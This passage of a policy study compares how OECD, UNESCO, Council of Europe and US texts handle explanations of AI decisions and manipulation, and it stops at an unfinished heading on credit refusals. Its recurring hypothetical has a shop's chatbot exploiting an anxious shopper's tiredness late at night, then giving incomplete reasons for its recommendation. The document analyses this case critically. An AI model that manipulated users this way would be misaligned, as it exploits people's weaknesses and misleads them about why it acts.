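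Generative AI provides the best argument for such a condition. If the shop's assistant writes a 200-word answer about sleep, a neural network produces it piece by piece through calculations involving billions of numbers, and no short list of factors explains the result. Most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe don't need such a list either. If the OECD demanded one for every answer, companies would ignore the demand or give reasons that merely sound right.

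The OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, also cautions that making a system explainable may mean reducing its variables to a number that people can follow, which can make it less accurate. Explainability may also endanger privacy or security, and its cost may burden small firms most. The concern about accuracy is weaker for credit files than for images or free text, as Rudin's three-rule model for predicting arrests suggests.

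But the OECD's condition covers more than generated content. It also applies to decisions with serious consequences and to the bank's points formula, which anyone can explain in a few lines. The 2019 text was already flexible enough for chatbot developers to rely on, because it called only for information that suited the context and the state of the art.

The revision weakened the description of what the applicant should receive, though it left him an unconditional claim to information he can use in a challenge. People whom a system affects but does not obviously harm gained something, at least in the wording. The G20's separate annex keeps the 2019 wording, so the more specific promise to the applicant remains in a text that China and Russia support.

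The OECD's commentary also suggests what an explanation might include, such as the main factors, the deciding factor, the data or logic behind the result, and why similar-looking cases ended differently. The last would tell the applicant why a neighbour with the same income got a loan. These suggestions are optional, since the commentary says only that AI actors "may consider" them.

### UNESCO's paragraphs on explanations

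In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, ordered a recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that government experts negotiated the draft online over two weeks in April and June 2021. On 23 November, 193 states adopted it by acclamation. UNESCO put the word "ethics" in the title. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post on the 2024 revision of its principles, explains that the OECD avoided the word because ethical values differ between cultures. UNESCO's recommendation has 141 paragraphs, and paragraphs 37 to 41 deal with transparency and explainability.

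According to paragraph 37 of the UNESCO recommendation, people may be unable to challenge a decision effectively without transparency, and this can infringe their rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. UNESCO adds that a lack of transparency limits the areas in which organisations can legally use such systems. The OECD's principle includes no such limit. If an explanation is not feasible, the OECD's text lets the organisation keep the system and omit the explanation, whereas UNESCO's reasoning implies that a court or a benefits office may sometimes have to do without the system.

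Paragraph 38 of the UNESCO recommendation contains most of what a person can ask for. For example, if a bank bases a decision on AI or uses AI to inform it, the bank should tell the applicant, who should be able to request explanatory information. If the decision affects the applicant's rights and freedoms, the applicant should also be able to obtain the reasons for it. The applicant should also be able to make submissions to a designated member of staff "able to review and correct the decision".

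The last item goes furthest beyond the OECD's principle. Suppose that €8,000 of the €12,000 in debts on the applicant's file belong to another man. With only his own €4,000 in debts, the applicant would score 40 + 30 − 6 + 2 = 66 and get the loan. Under the OECD's principle, he should receive information that lets him challenge the score, but the bank does not have to assign anyone to hear the challenge. UNESCO wants the bank to designate an employee who can review the file and reverse the refusal.

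A bank might object that refusing a loan affects no "rights and freedoms", because nobody has a right to a loan. The applicant could answer that he has a right not to suffer discrimination, and that he needs to see the bank's reasons to tell whether it respected that right. The family whose benefit stopped has an easier case, because social security is itself a human right.

Under paragraph 39 of UNESCO's recommendation, transparency may include insight into the factors behind a specific decision, and where there is a serious threat to human rights it may require an organisation to share code or datasets. By contrast, the OECD's commentary states that transparency does not generally extend to code or datasets, because they may be trade secrets and too technical to help anyone understand a result. The technical objection applies to the applicant, who could do little with the bank's code, but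 less to a regulator or a university group acting for thousands of applicants.

Paragraph 40 defines explainability more ambitiously than the OECD does. Under its definition, a system is explainable if its outcome is intelligible and people can understand the input, the output and "the functioning of each algorithmic building block". The bank's points formula would meet this definition, but a large neural network would not. UNESCO then softens the definition by saying that outcomes and the steps leading to them "should aim to be" understandable, as appropriate to the context.

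Under the same paragraph, people should get a "meaningful explanation" with the decision, without having to ask for it, if the effects of an AI application on its end user are "not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk". A mortgage refusal that causes the applicant to lose a house meets this threshold. An overdraft refusal probably does not if another bank grants the applicant an overdraft the next morning. The shopper's case also falls below the threshold, as it did with the European expert group, because the €300 sleep tracker can be returned within thirty days.

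This threshold refers to users, as do the questions in ALTAI (the European group's self-assessment list), and "users" may mean the loan officer rather than the applicant. The applicant is safer relying on paragraph 38, which refers to people and individuals. UNESCO does not define "meaningful" or ask anyone to check that an explanation is faithful to the model. Paragraph 41 links transparency and explainability to accountability and trustworthiness but adds no further duty.

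The UNESCO recommendation also limits how much explanation it requires. The amount should suit the context and the impact, and organisations may have to balance it against privacy, safety and security. Under paragraph 70, governments should set clear requirements for explainability but take account of the "feasibility" of each system. UNESCO makes this allowance for practicality in its advice to governments writing rules, while the OECD makes it in the clause that the bank would apply to itself.

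The OECD asks for more than UNESCO in some respects. It calls for plain language, names the kinds of information an explanation may draw on, and makes no exception for temporary or easily reversible effects. It also mentions the workplace, where software may supervise employees for years.

### Manipulation and machines that seem human

Neither version of the OECD's text contains the words "manipulation" or "deception", but Principle 1.2 lists the autonomy of individuals among the values that AI actors should respect. In 2024 the OECD added disinformation to this principle, asked for safeguards against misuse, and replaced "capacity for human determination" with "capacity for human agency and oversight". It also called for mechanisms to strengthen the integrity of information where technically feasible.

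None of the new wording fits the shopper's case. The assistant told her nothing false, so disinformation was not the problem. It also did what the shop had set it up to do, so the shop could deny any misuse. Only the general reference to autonomy remains, and the OECD does not explain what would violate autonomy.

The revised principle 1.3 may help the shop's customer more than the OECD intended. It covers recommendations, applies to anyone affected, and mentions the sources of data and the factors behind a result. If the shop took it seriously, it would tell her what she needed to know, which is that it had used months of conversations, her worries about her health and the hours when she tends to buy. But the shop could decide that this information was not "useful", or display the familiar line "recommended because of your interests". The 2019 wording offered her less because it reserved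 plain information for people who wanted to challenge a harmful outcome, and she did not know that she had anything to challenge.

The UNESCO recommendation has more on this subject, spread across several sections. One of its values is that AI should not undermine "freedom and autonomous decision-making" (paragraph 24). Under the principle of awareness and literacy, it calls for public education to protect people from "undue influence" (paragraph 44). It also says that governments, companies and civil society should investigate how AI-based recommendations affect people's autonomy in making decisions (paragraph 51), and that governments should ensure an appropriate level of data protection where companies use personal data for micro-targeted advertising, which tailors messages to small groups or individuals (paragraph 73).

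The UNESCO recommendation refers directly to manipulation only in paragraph 125, in the policy chapter on health and social well-being. Under that paragraph, governments should develop guidelines on interactions between people and robots, including chatbots and companion robots, and pay special attention to the use of AI "to manipulate and abuse human cognitive biases". This is closer to the shopper's case than anything in the OECD's text, because the shop exploited a predictable weakness in her judgment. But a trade ministry looking for guidance on shopping assistants would have little reason to search a chapter on health, and the chapter on the economy mentions consumer protection only in general terms.

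UNESCO again goes further than the OECD on machines that imitate people. The OECD wants people to know when they are interacting with AI, and UNESCO adds that they should be able to refuse and ask for a human instead (paragraph 127). It extends this to systems that imitate animals, which matters for children's toys. UNESCO also asks governments to raise awareness of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to machines, including in the language people use about them, and to consider limits on it (paragraph 128). It calls for research on the mental effects of AI, including addiction, and on long-term use by children and young people (paragraphs 124 and 129).

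A government could follow nearly all of UNESCO's advice on manipulation by funding studies and running an awareness campaign. The recommendation does not define manipulation, ask governments to prohibit it or require companies to disclose that they designed a message to influence someone. UNESCO's members did agree that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, but they did not agree on a similar prohibition against manipulation.

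The OECD and UNESCO, like the European expert group, do not consider that an explanation might itself mislead. UNESCO writes that transparency should help people understand and "foster trust", and the OECD hopes, in its commentary, that public discussion will "increase acceptance and trust".

### How the two bodies keep track

By December 2023 the OECD's text had 46 adherents: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The European Union became the 47th in May 2024. According to the OECD, Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that now works jointly with the OECD, in February 2026. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists adherence as a condition for new members of the partnership, so the total has probably risen to at least 48.

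To monitor progress, the OECD asks contact points in each country to report new policies twice a year, and publishes the answers in a database. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 that the adherents and the European Union had reported. By May 2026 it covered more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, according to the OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is the database's entry on the UNESCO text. The next full report is due within five years of the 2024 revision.

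These figures measure what governments report doing, not how many banks explain their refusals. In its 2024 report, the OECD found "progress" on principle 1.3, citing public registers of algorithms in Helsinki and Amsterdam and a British standard for describing government software. It also cited a 2016 French law on algorithms in government and the EU's data protection regulation of the same year, but neither can be a result of the principle, which the OECD wrote three years later.

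UNESCO leaves monitoring to its members, each according to its "specific conditions". Its main tool is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which assesses a country's laws, institutions and skills and ends with advice to the government. ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* (2023) reported 50 participating countries that year. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a figure of nearly 60, mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, and describes implementation as still at an early stage.

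Indice Latam reports that Chile was the first country to finish and publish its assessment. A consulting firm under contract to UNESCO worked with the government to carry it out in less than a year. Bangladesh followed in November 2025, and India launched its report at an international AI summit in New Delhi in 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). An assessment can show that a country lacks a law on automated decisions, but it does not test whether a company there has appointed the staff member described in paragraph 38. UNESCO also planned a separate ethical impact assessment for individual AI systems, which comes closer to testing this, but it is also voluntary.

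### Did national rules copy the wording?

The clearest case of copying is the OECD's revised definition of an "AI system", which the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both adopted. The definition determines which software those laws cover, but not what anyone has to explain.

The influence of the principles themselves is less direct. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea (which has since passed an AI law) and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies draw on them, and the OECD sees them reflected in the cross-sector principles of Israel and the United Kingdom. A strategy can cite principle 1.3 without entitling a loan applicant to an explanation.

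Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* compares the principle with national AI rules, including Chinese regulations and American guidance. It describes a "patchwork" of three kinds of measure: marks on AI output, duties to disclose information unprompted, and rights to request it. Even countries that chose the same measure differ in the details. States agreed on the principle in 2019 but wrote different rules, so a person who wants to know why an AI system turned them down has to look at the law of the country where it happened.

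## The Council of Europe's declaration on manipulation and its AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, took up manipulation before the OECD or UNESCO had adopted any AI principles. Its court in Strasbourg hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. On 13 February 2019 its Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments take decisions, issued the *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes*. In May 2024 the committee adopted a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention. The declaration is soft law, but the treaty will bind the states that join it once enough of them have done so.

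### How the ministers described manipulation

The ministers first say that people give up personal information in return for small conveniences, and that few realise how much their devices collect. Software can use these ordinary records to infer intimate details, such as a shopper's worries about her health. An organisation can then sort people by their profiles and micro-target them.

They also described how such a system can exploit people without anyone planning it. Developers set a goal, and the system keeps searching for the best way to reach it. If a shop's goal is sales, its assistant may learn to write to anxious customers at one in the morning, although no employee decided to target tired people.

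The ministers believed that machine learning can predict choices and also influence emotions and thoughts, sometimes subliminally. They warned that "fine grained, sub-conscious and personalised" persuasion may affect people's "cognitive autonomy". They didn't define this term but linked it to the right to form opinions and take independent decisions, so it roughly means control over how you make up your mind. The European Convention already protects freedom of thought and the freedom to hold opinions, but the ministers went further by referring to a right to form opinions and take decisions "independently of automated systems".

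This approach suits the shopper's case better than the European expert group's scale, where the case ranked near the bottom because the recommendation contained no error. The ministers objected to the exploitation of "accurate predictive knowledge", so the shop could not defend itself by showing that its profile was correct. The fact that she lost only €300 would not matter much either, because the harm lies in the interference with her decision.

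The ministers cited no studies of how well such persuasion works, and they admitted that its effects "remain underexplored". The declaration is therefore evidence of what governments feared in 2019, but not of how often people are manipulated.

### Three marks of unacceptable manipulation

The ministers asked governments to hold public debates on where permissible persuasion ends, rather than defining manipulation themselves. To start the debate, they suggested that influence may be unacceptable if it is subliminal, exploits existing vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or encroaches on the "independence and authenticity" of a person's decisions. One of these can be enough, since the ministers joined them with "and/or".

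Whether the chatbot's message was subliminal depends on how strictly one reads the word. Strictly, a subliminal message is one that people cannot consciously perceive, such as a picture that flashes by too fast to see. The chatbot's message doesn't fit that definition, because the shopper read every word about the sleep tracker, even though she could not tell why it arrived at that hour and focused on her health. The ministers also wrote of "sub-conscious" persuasion, which suggests a looser sense that might include hidden targeting, but a shop's lawyer would insist on the strict one.

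The mark concerning vulnerabilities easily fits her case, because the assistant waited until she was tired. But it is so broad that it also fits other practices that exploit a predictable weakness, such as putting chocolate beside a supermarket till or setting a price at €9.99. The ministers gave no threshold for how serious the weakness, the intent or the harm has to be.

Whether her decision was independent depends on how she would have reacted if she had known about the targeting. If she would have closed the chat in annoyance, the shop's influence depended on her ignorance, but if she would have bought it anyway, the decision looks more like her own. Customers would react differently, which makes this criterion hard for a regulator to apply to a system that serves millions.

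The ministers encouraged governments to put effective legal guarantees in place against such interference and to consider protections beyond data protection law. They also asked for senior-level attention to the problem, because it often falls between the responsibilities of existing authorities. A data protection office may check only whether the shop had permission to use the chats, and a consumer agency may check only whether the shop's claims about the tracker were true.

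Explanations have almost no place in the declaration. The ministers mentioned transparency once, as something industry should increase, and otherwise relied on teaching the public how companies use data. A shopper might know that shops build profiles of their customers and still not notice, late at night, that a shop is using hers.

### From a declaration to a treaty

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty to May 2019, when the ministers asked for a study of whether a legal framework was feasible. The committee that carried out the study proposed a framework convention as one option. Such a treaty sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable freedom in how they apply them, whereas an ordinary convention contains more concrete duties and gives rights to individuals. The committee thought that more states would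 agree to be bound by a framework convention, and that it would avoid detailed rules that might be premature and rigid regulation that could obstruct innovation.

The European Union and eleven countries from outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined the negotiations. The committee of ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The Council of Europe (2024) addresses nearly every article to "each Party", meaning each state that joins (or the EU). The bank and the shop would have no duties under the treaty itself, only under whatever laws and other measures those states have.

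The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the 2019 declaration first among the documents on AI that the negotiators took into account. According to the report, the drafters aimed to make existing human rights work when AI is involved, not to create new ones.

### Dignity, autonomy and transparency

Article 7 only requires states to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in relation to AI. The drafters describe autonomy as the capacity for self-determination and say people should have control over the use and impact of AI in their lives. They considered the article particularly appropriate because AI systems are capable of "imitation and manipulation". They also warn against treating people as mere data points and against making machines seem human in ways that interfere with dignity.

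Article 8 obliges states to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that suit the context and the risks, including for identifying AI-generated content. Each state decides what counts as adequate. The drafters suggest that organisations disclose a system's purpose, known limitations and training methods, and tell people how far an important decision was automated. States have to balance this openness against privacy, trade secrets, national security and other interests.

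The word "explainability" does not occur in the treaty. In December 2023 it was still in one of several options for the preamble, alongside human agency, according to a draft in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The negotiators chose different wording, and the term now appears only in the explanatory report, where the drafters treat explainability and interpretability as two aspects of transparency.

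The treaty's explanatory report defines explainability as the capacity to provide, subject to technical feasibility and the state of the art, "sufficiently understandable explanations" of why a system produces its predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It calls this particularly crucial in sensitive fields such as healthcare, immigration, criminal justice and finance, which includes the loan applicant's case. But its example of what he might receive is only a list of the factors the system considers. The bank could send every customer the same line, "income, debt and time in current job". The applicant would learn which facts the model uses, but not that his job history lowered his score more than his income did.

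The drafters define interpretability as the ability to understand how a system makes its predictions or decisions, then restate it as the extent to which outputs "can be made accessible and understandable" to experts and non-experts. This is broader than the usual technical sense, because a neural network with good explanation software might qualify even if nobody could follow the network itself. The drafters admit that even a system's designers often cannot trace the exact path to an outcome, and conclude that transparency in such cases is a matter of degree. They do not discuss whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

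### Remedies and procedural safeguards

Article 14 comes closest to a duty to explain. It requires states to make effective remedies available for human rights violations that result from AI, to the extent that their international obligations already require remedies. To support this, states must ensure that organisations document relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, give it to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", make it available to the people affected. The information must be enough for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". They must also have an effective way to complain to an authority.

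How much information is sufficient depends on the complaint. With a copy of his file, the applicant could prove that it includes another man's debts, but not that the model discriminates. To prove discrimination, he would need to know how the model scores other groups, which an authority with access to the bank's records could find out. Unlike the OECD's revised clause on understanding a result, Article 14 has no exception for cases where an explanation is not "feasible and useful".

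The article has other limits. The drafters leave states to decide which systems could "significantly affect" human rights and what "substantially informed" means. They discuss possible harms involving welfare benefits, creditworthiness and targeted advertising, and say that some adverse effects could amount to human rights violations. A state could still conclude that a loan refusal violates no right unless it involves discrimination or misuse of personal data.

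Where AI significantly affects human rights, Article 15 of the treaty requires states to ensure that people have effective procedural guarantees under existing law. States must also "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a human. The drafters link this notice to the risk of manipulation and deception and give chatbots on government websites as an example. They see no need for a notice where the use of AI is obvious.

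Earlier drafts of the article contained stronger protections, as Amoroso (2025) shows in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* The first draft, of June 2022, included a right to have a human review decisions that affect a person's rights or legal interests, and the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human instead of a machine. The negotiators had removed the right to review by July 2023 and the option of dealing with a human by December. In the last round, they also removed a remaining phrase about the importance of human review. The drafting group met behind closed doors, so the drafts don't show who asked for these changes, but Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement.

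Human review remains in the explanatory report as the drafters' only example of an effective guarantee. This gives it limited legal weight, because the drafters state that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. In Amoroso's view, courts may consult the report where the treaty is unclear, but the drafters' use of "should" makes human review preferred rather than compulsory. Amoroso argues that a duty may still follow from general human rights law, which obliges states to take active steps to protect people. AI systems make strange errors that a person would often notice, so a human check protects rights in a way that a second machine might not. This argument would help the applicant only if a court accepted it, whereas UNESCO's voluntary recommendation calls for human review outright.

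### How much of the 2019 concern survived

| Declaration of 2019 | Framework Convention of 2024 |
|---|---|
| A right to form opinions and take decisions independently of automated systems | Article 5 protects the ability to "freely form opinions" as part of democratic processes; Article 7 protects autonomy in general terms |
| Three marks of unacceptable manipulation | None |
| Effective legal guarantees against such manipulation | Article 16 has states assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
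| Protections that go beyond data protection | Article 11 relies on privacy and data protection, together with safeguards from existing law |
| Public education about data and algorithms | Article 20 has states promote digital literacy |

The treaty does not use the words "manipulation" or "subliminal". The drafters mention manipulation in their comments on Articles 5, 7 and 15, but they do not repeat the three marks or offer another test. The concern about manipulation therefore remains mostly as a reason to protect autonomy.

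Article 7 will bind the states that join, which the declaration never did, but it is less precise. It doesn't specify that governments have to prevent things like late-night messages to anxious customers. Article 5's protection of opinions is of little use to the shopper because it concerns public debate and democracy. The drafters add that the treaty does not expressly regulate "the economic and market aspects" of AI, which a trade ministry could take as permission to leave shopping assistants alone. The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some manipulative systems.

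### Are the duties too loose?

The phrase "adopt or maintain" recurs throughout the treaty and lets a state comply by keeping the laws it already has. According to the drafters, even non-binding guidance can count as a measure. PACE's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), an opinion from the assembly of national parliamentarians that advises the ministers, described many of the provisions as "very general and abstract". The assembly proposed adding human review to Article 15. It also wanted Article 16 to require states to create mechanisms for banning or limiting unacceptable uses, not just to assess whether a ban is needed. The ministers adopted neither change, based on a comparison of the final treaty with the draft they had sent to the assembly, the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024).

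Stoyanova agrees that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, but denies that abstract wording has to mean weak duties. The treaty requires the use of AI to be consistent with human rights law, which is binding and enforceable. The treaty's principles can also guide judges. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention, so it might read the right to private life in light of Article 7 of the AI treaty.

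This reply is plausible for the long run, but it offers the applicant little for now, since he would have to take his case through the national courts and then to Strasbourg to learn what "adequate transparency" means. The treaty has no court of its own. Each state that joins has to appoint an independent body to oversee compliance, and the member states will meet as a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them.

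### The choice over private companies

States have to apply the treaty in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. The treaty would therefore cover the family whose benefit stopped, even if the benefits office had hired a contractor to run the software. For other companies, including the bank and the shop, Article 3 lets each state either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Each state must announce its choice in a formal declaration.

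During the final negotiations, ECNL (2024), a European centre for non-profit law, published an appeal by civil society groups against letting states exempt companies from the treaty. The groups warned that this would give big technology firms a "blank check" and leave people with little protection against systems prone to "human manipulation". The parliamentary assembly called the final compromise a "significant loophole", since private firms develop and run many AI systems. The objection matters especially for manipulation, because the businesses with the most to gain from it are private.

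The drafters answer that no state may ignore private companies. A state must address the risks whichever option it chooses, and choosing the looser one does not release it from its existing human rights obligations. The drafters expect states that hold back at first to do more as their regulation develops. Despite their criticism, the parliamentarians also hoped for progress through peer pressure, since each state has to report on its measures within two years of joining. But a state may amend its declaration at any time, and the treaty does not require amendments to increase protection.

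The declarations made so far differ on private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway and the EU have said they will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, the EU mainly through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. If all three were bound by the treaty, an applicant refused by a bank in Oslo could cite Article 14 when asking what the government owed him, while an applicant in Kyiv would first have to find out which measures Ukraine had taken.

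### Not yet in force

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Signing only signals support, whereas ratifying expresses consent to be bound. The Council of Europe (2026) reports that the EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. When Albania signed on 15 June, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories: the EU, 15 of its own member states, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

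In October 2026 the Dutch database still listed only the EU's ratification and gave no date of entry into force. The treaty therefore needed at least four more. Three of them have to come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. The treaty can take effect no sooner than three months after the fifth ratification. If the other four had all arrived in December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

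Some websites state that the treaty took effect in 2025. For example, an August 2025 update to Werner's (2024) article *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* gives the date as 1 November 2025 and names the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. The Dutch database lists the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and does not list France separately. Stoyanova, whose count of signatories includes Uruguay and so dates from September 2025 or later, also found that no state had ratified the treaty.

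Until the treaty enters into force, no state has to report on its measures and the Conference of the Parties cannot meet, so the peer pressure the parliamentarians hoped for has not begun.

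## The United States: research funding, NIST's four principles and credit notices

US agencies were funding research on explanations and publishing voluntary guidance about them long before the United States signed the Council of Europe's treaty. The country's strongest duty to give reasons is older than both the research and the guidance, and comes from a 1970s consumer law that covers only credit.

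### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, launched a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI). Researchers had used the abbreviation since 2004, but *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits DARPA with making it popular.

DARPA had military users in mind, such as an analyst deciding whether to pass on a video that software has flagged as suspicious, or an operator deciding how far to rely on a drone that steers itself. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the agency wanted these users to get explanations of individual decisions, understand a system's strengths and weaknesses, foresee its behaviour and perhaps correct its mistakes. It also wanted the new models to remain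 highly accurate. In a bank, these aims would help the loan officer who works with the credit score, but would help the refused applicant only indirectly.

The agency proposed three technical strategies. In "deep explanation", researchers alter a neural network so that it learns features people can name. "Interpretable models" are built with a structure that people can follow. In "model induction", researchers treat a finished model as a black box and infer a simpler approximation from its behaviour. A bank that bought software it cannot inspect from a contractor can use only model induction, but the approximation may not represent the model accurately.

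The research ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams each built an explainable model and an interface to present its explanations, then tested them on people. The teams worked on data analysis, such as recognising events in video, or on autonomy, such as controlling a simulated vehicle. A separate group studied the psychology of explanation and produced a literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019).

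Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, drew four lessons from their part in the programme. Developers have to tailor explanations closely to the situation. Many agents trained by trial and error seemed to perform well but were so brittle that they were hard to explain. Models of cause and effect allowed rich explanations, but it was not always obvious how to present them. People formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often held on to them.

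The lesson about brittle agents matters most for the guidelines, which are generally written as if a system has a stable way of deciding that only needs to be described. If tiny edits to an application greatly change a model's score, an explanation of one refusal does little to help the applicant predict the result of his next application.

### NIST's four principles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) set out the agency's view of what makes an AI system explainable. They accepted that some systems need no explanation and addressed only those intended or required to be explainable.

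Under the first principle, "explanation", a system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Phillips and colleagues deliberately defined this broadly, so the evidence doesn't have to be correct, informative or intelligible. For example, the bank could comply by sending the applicant a list of all the parameters in its neural network.

An explanation is "meaningful" if its intended recipient understands it. This depends on the recipient's knowledge and purpose, and changes as people gain experience. The report cites research suggesting that people more easily understand why a system did something than why it did not do something else. This is a problem for rejected loan applicants, who mostly want to know why they did not get the loan.

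"Explanation accuracy" means the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output, which researchers also call faithfulness. It differs from the accuracy of the decision. Suppose the bank counted another man's debts and told the applicant, "Recorded debts of €12,000 lowered your score." The decision was wrong, but the explanation was accurate and would help him find the mistake. A bank could also correctly refuse someone who cannot afford a loan but give him a reason its model never used.

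The European expert group, the OECD and UNESCO did not require this kind of accuracy. The reasons that the tired shopper received also fail to meet the principle. Each was true, but together they explained the recommendation inaccurately because they left out why the assistant made it. The principle is hard to enforce because researchers have standard measures for the accuracy of decisions but were still developing them for explanations.

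"Knowledge limits" means that a system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of bird-identification software, which should decline to name a species if the picture shows an apple or if the bird is too blurred. Likewise, a bank that built its model on local credit records should not let the model refuse a newcomer whose records are all abroad. The points formula produces a score for anyone, so the bank would have to add this check itself.

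### When clarity and accuracy conflict

Phillips and colleagues point out that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to many readers, while a short one may be clear but leave out much of how the system works. This conflict hardly arises with the bank's simple points formula. But suppose its model instead subtracted 2.5 points for each €1,000 of debt if a customer had been in his job for less than two years, and 1 point otherwise. The applicant, who owes €12,000 and has been in his job for one year, would lose 30 points for his debts. A year later, he would lose only 12 points for the same debts.

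"Your debts were too high" is easy to understand, but it leaves out that the applicant could simply wait. A full explanation would include how debt and job history interact, but a neural network may contain thousands of such interactions. At some point, adding more of them makes the explanation more accurate but harder for the applicant to understand.

In their report, Phillips and colleagues say the right balance between brevity and detail depends on the situation. They defend the American weather service's message "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which gives almost no reasons, on the grounds that people have to act quickly. A refused borrower has weeks to read the letter, so a bank has less excuse for brevity. Phillips and colleagues also consider a system more explainable if it can produce several types of explanation. A bank could, for example, send one plain sentence and offer the details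 on request.

They warn that people can learn trade secrets from explanations, especially by combining several. The bank's points formula has only four unknown numbers: the starting score and the weights for income, debt and time in the job. Four customers in sufficiently different circumstances could work out all of them by comparing their data and exact scores.

### The risk framework: what, how and why

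Congress told NIST in 2020 to develop a broader framework for managing the risks of AI, which NIST published in 2023 as the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*. The framework is voluntary and organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI.

Transparency, as NIST uses the term, covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it did so and what the result means to the user. Transparency would show the applicant that software gave him 54 points and that the bank lends at 60. Explainability would show him the sum, 40 + 30 − 18 + 2. Interpretability would show him what a score of 54 means, for example that the bank expects one in eight such borrowers to fall behind on payments.

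NIST defines interpretability in terms of what a system's output means, which differs from the usual technical definition. Its definition is useful because somebody can follow every step of a calculation and still not know what the answer stands for. But a company that promises an "interpretable" system under NIST's framework has not promised a model that people can follow directly.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", for public comment, so version 1.0 remained the latest finished text.

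In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "SI", short for "super intelligence", although some still use "AI", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, explains that "SI" covers the technologies that the law already defined as artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A simple credit model may therefore count as super intelligence.

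### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper with five principles. Under the "notice and explanation" principle, people should know that an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them. This applies even when the system is only one input among several, so the principle would still cover a bank's use of such a system if an officer signed the refusal. The Blueprint also calls for plain language and for naming whoever is responsible for the system.

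In one of its examples, an older woman with disabilities lost home care paid for by Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Her lawyer could not find out why until a witness mentioned in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm.

The Blueprint calls for explanations that are "technically valid, meaningful and useful". Its detailed guidance accepts simplification only if it is scientifically supportable, and suggests stating an explanation's margin of error where appropriate. Where the consequences are serious, it recommends fully transparent models over explanations constructed after the decision. This recommendation is close to Rudin's 2019 proposal and stricter than anything in the European expert group's text.

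The Blueprint has no principle on manipulation. Only its guidance on privacy and consent rejects "dark patterns", meaning designs that obscure or manipulate a user's choice. The privacy principle may also help the shopper because it limits the use of sensitive data, including inferences about health, to necessary functions. The shop would struggle to show that it needed to infer her health worries to sell her a sleep tracker.

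None of this was binding. The Blueprint stated that it was not US government policy. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 went a little further by encouraging regulators to clarify their expectations about companies' ability to explain their AI models. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. The Blueprint did not need to be repealed, and it remains available on an archived copy of the Biden White House website.

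### Reasons for refusing credit

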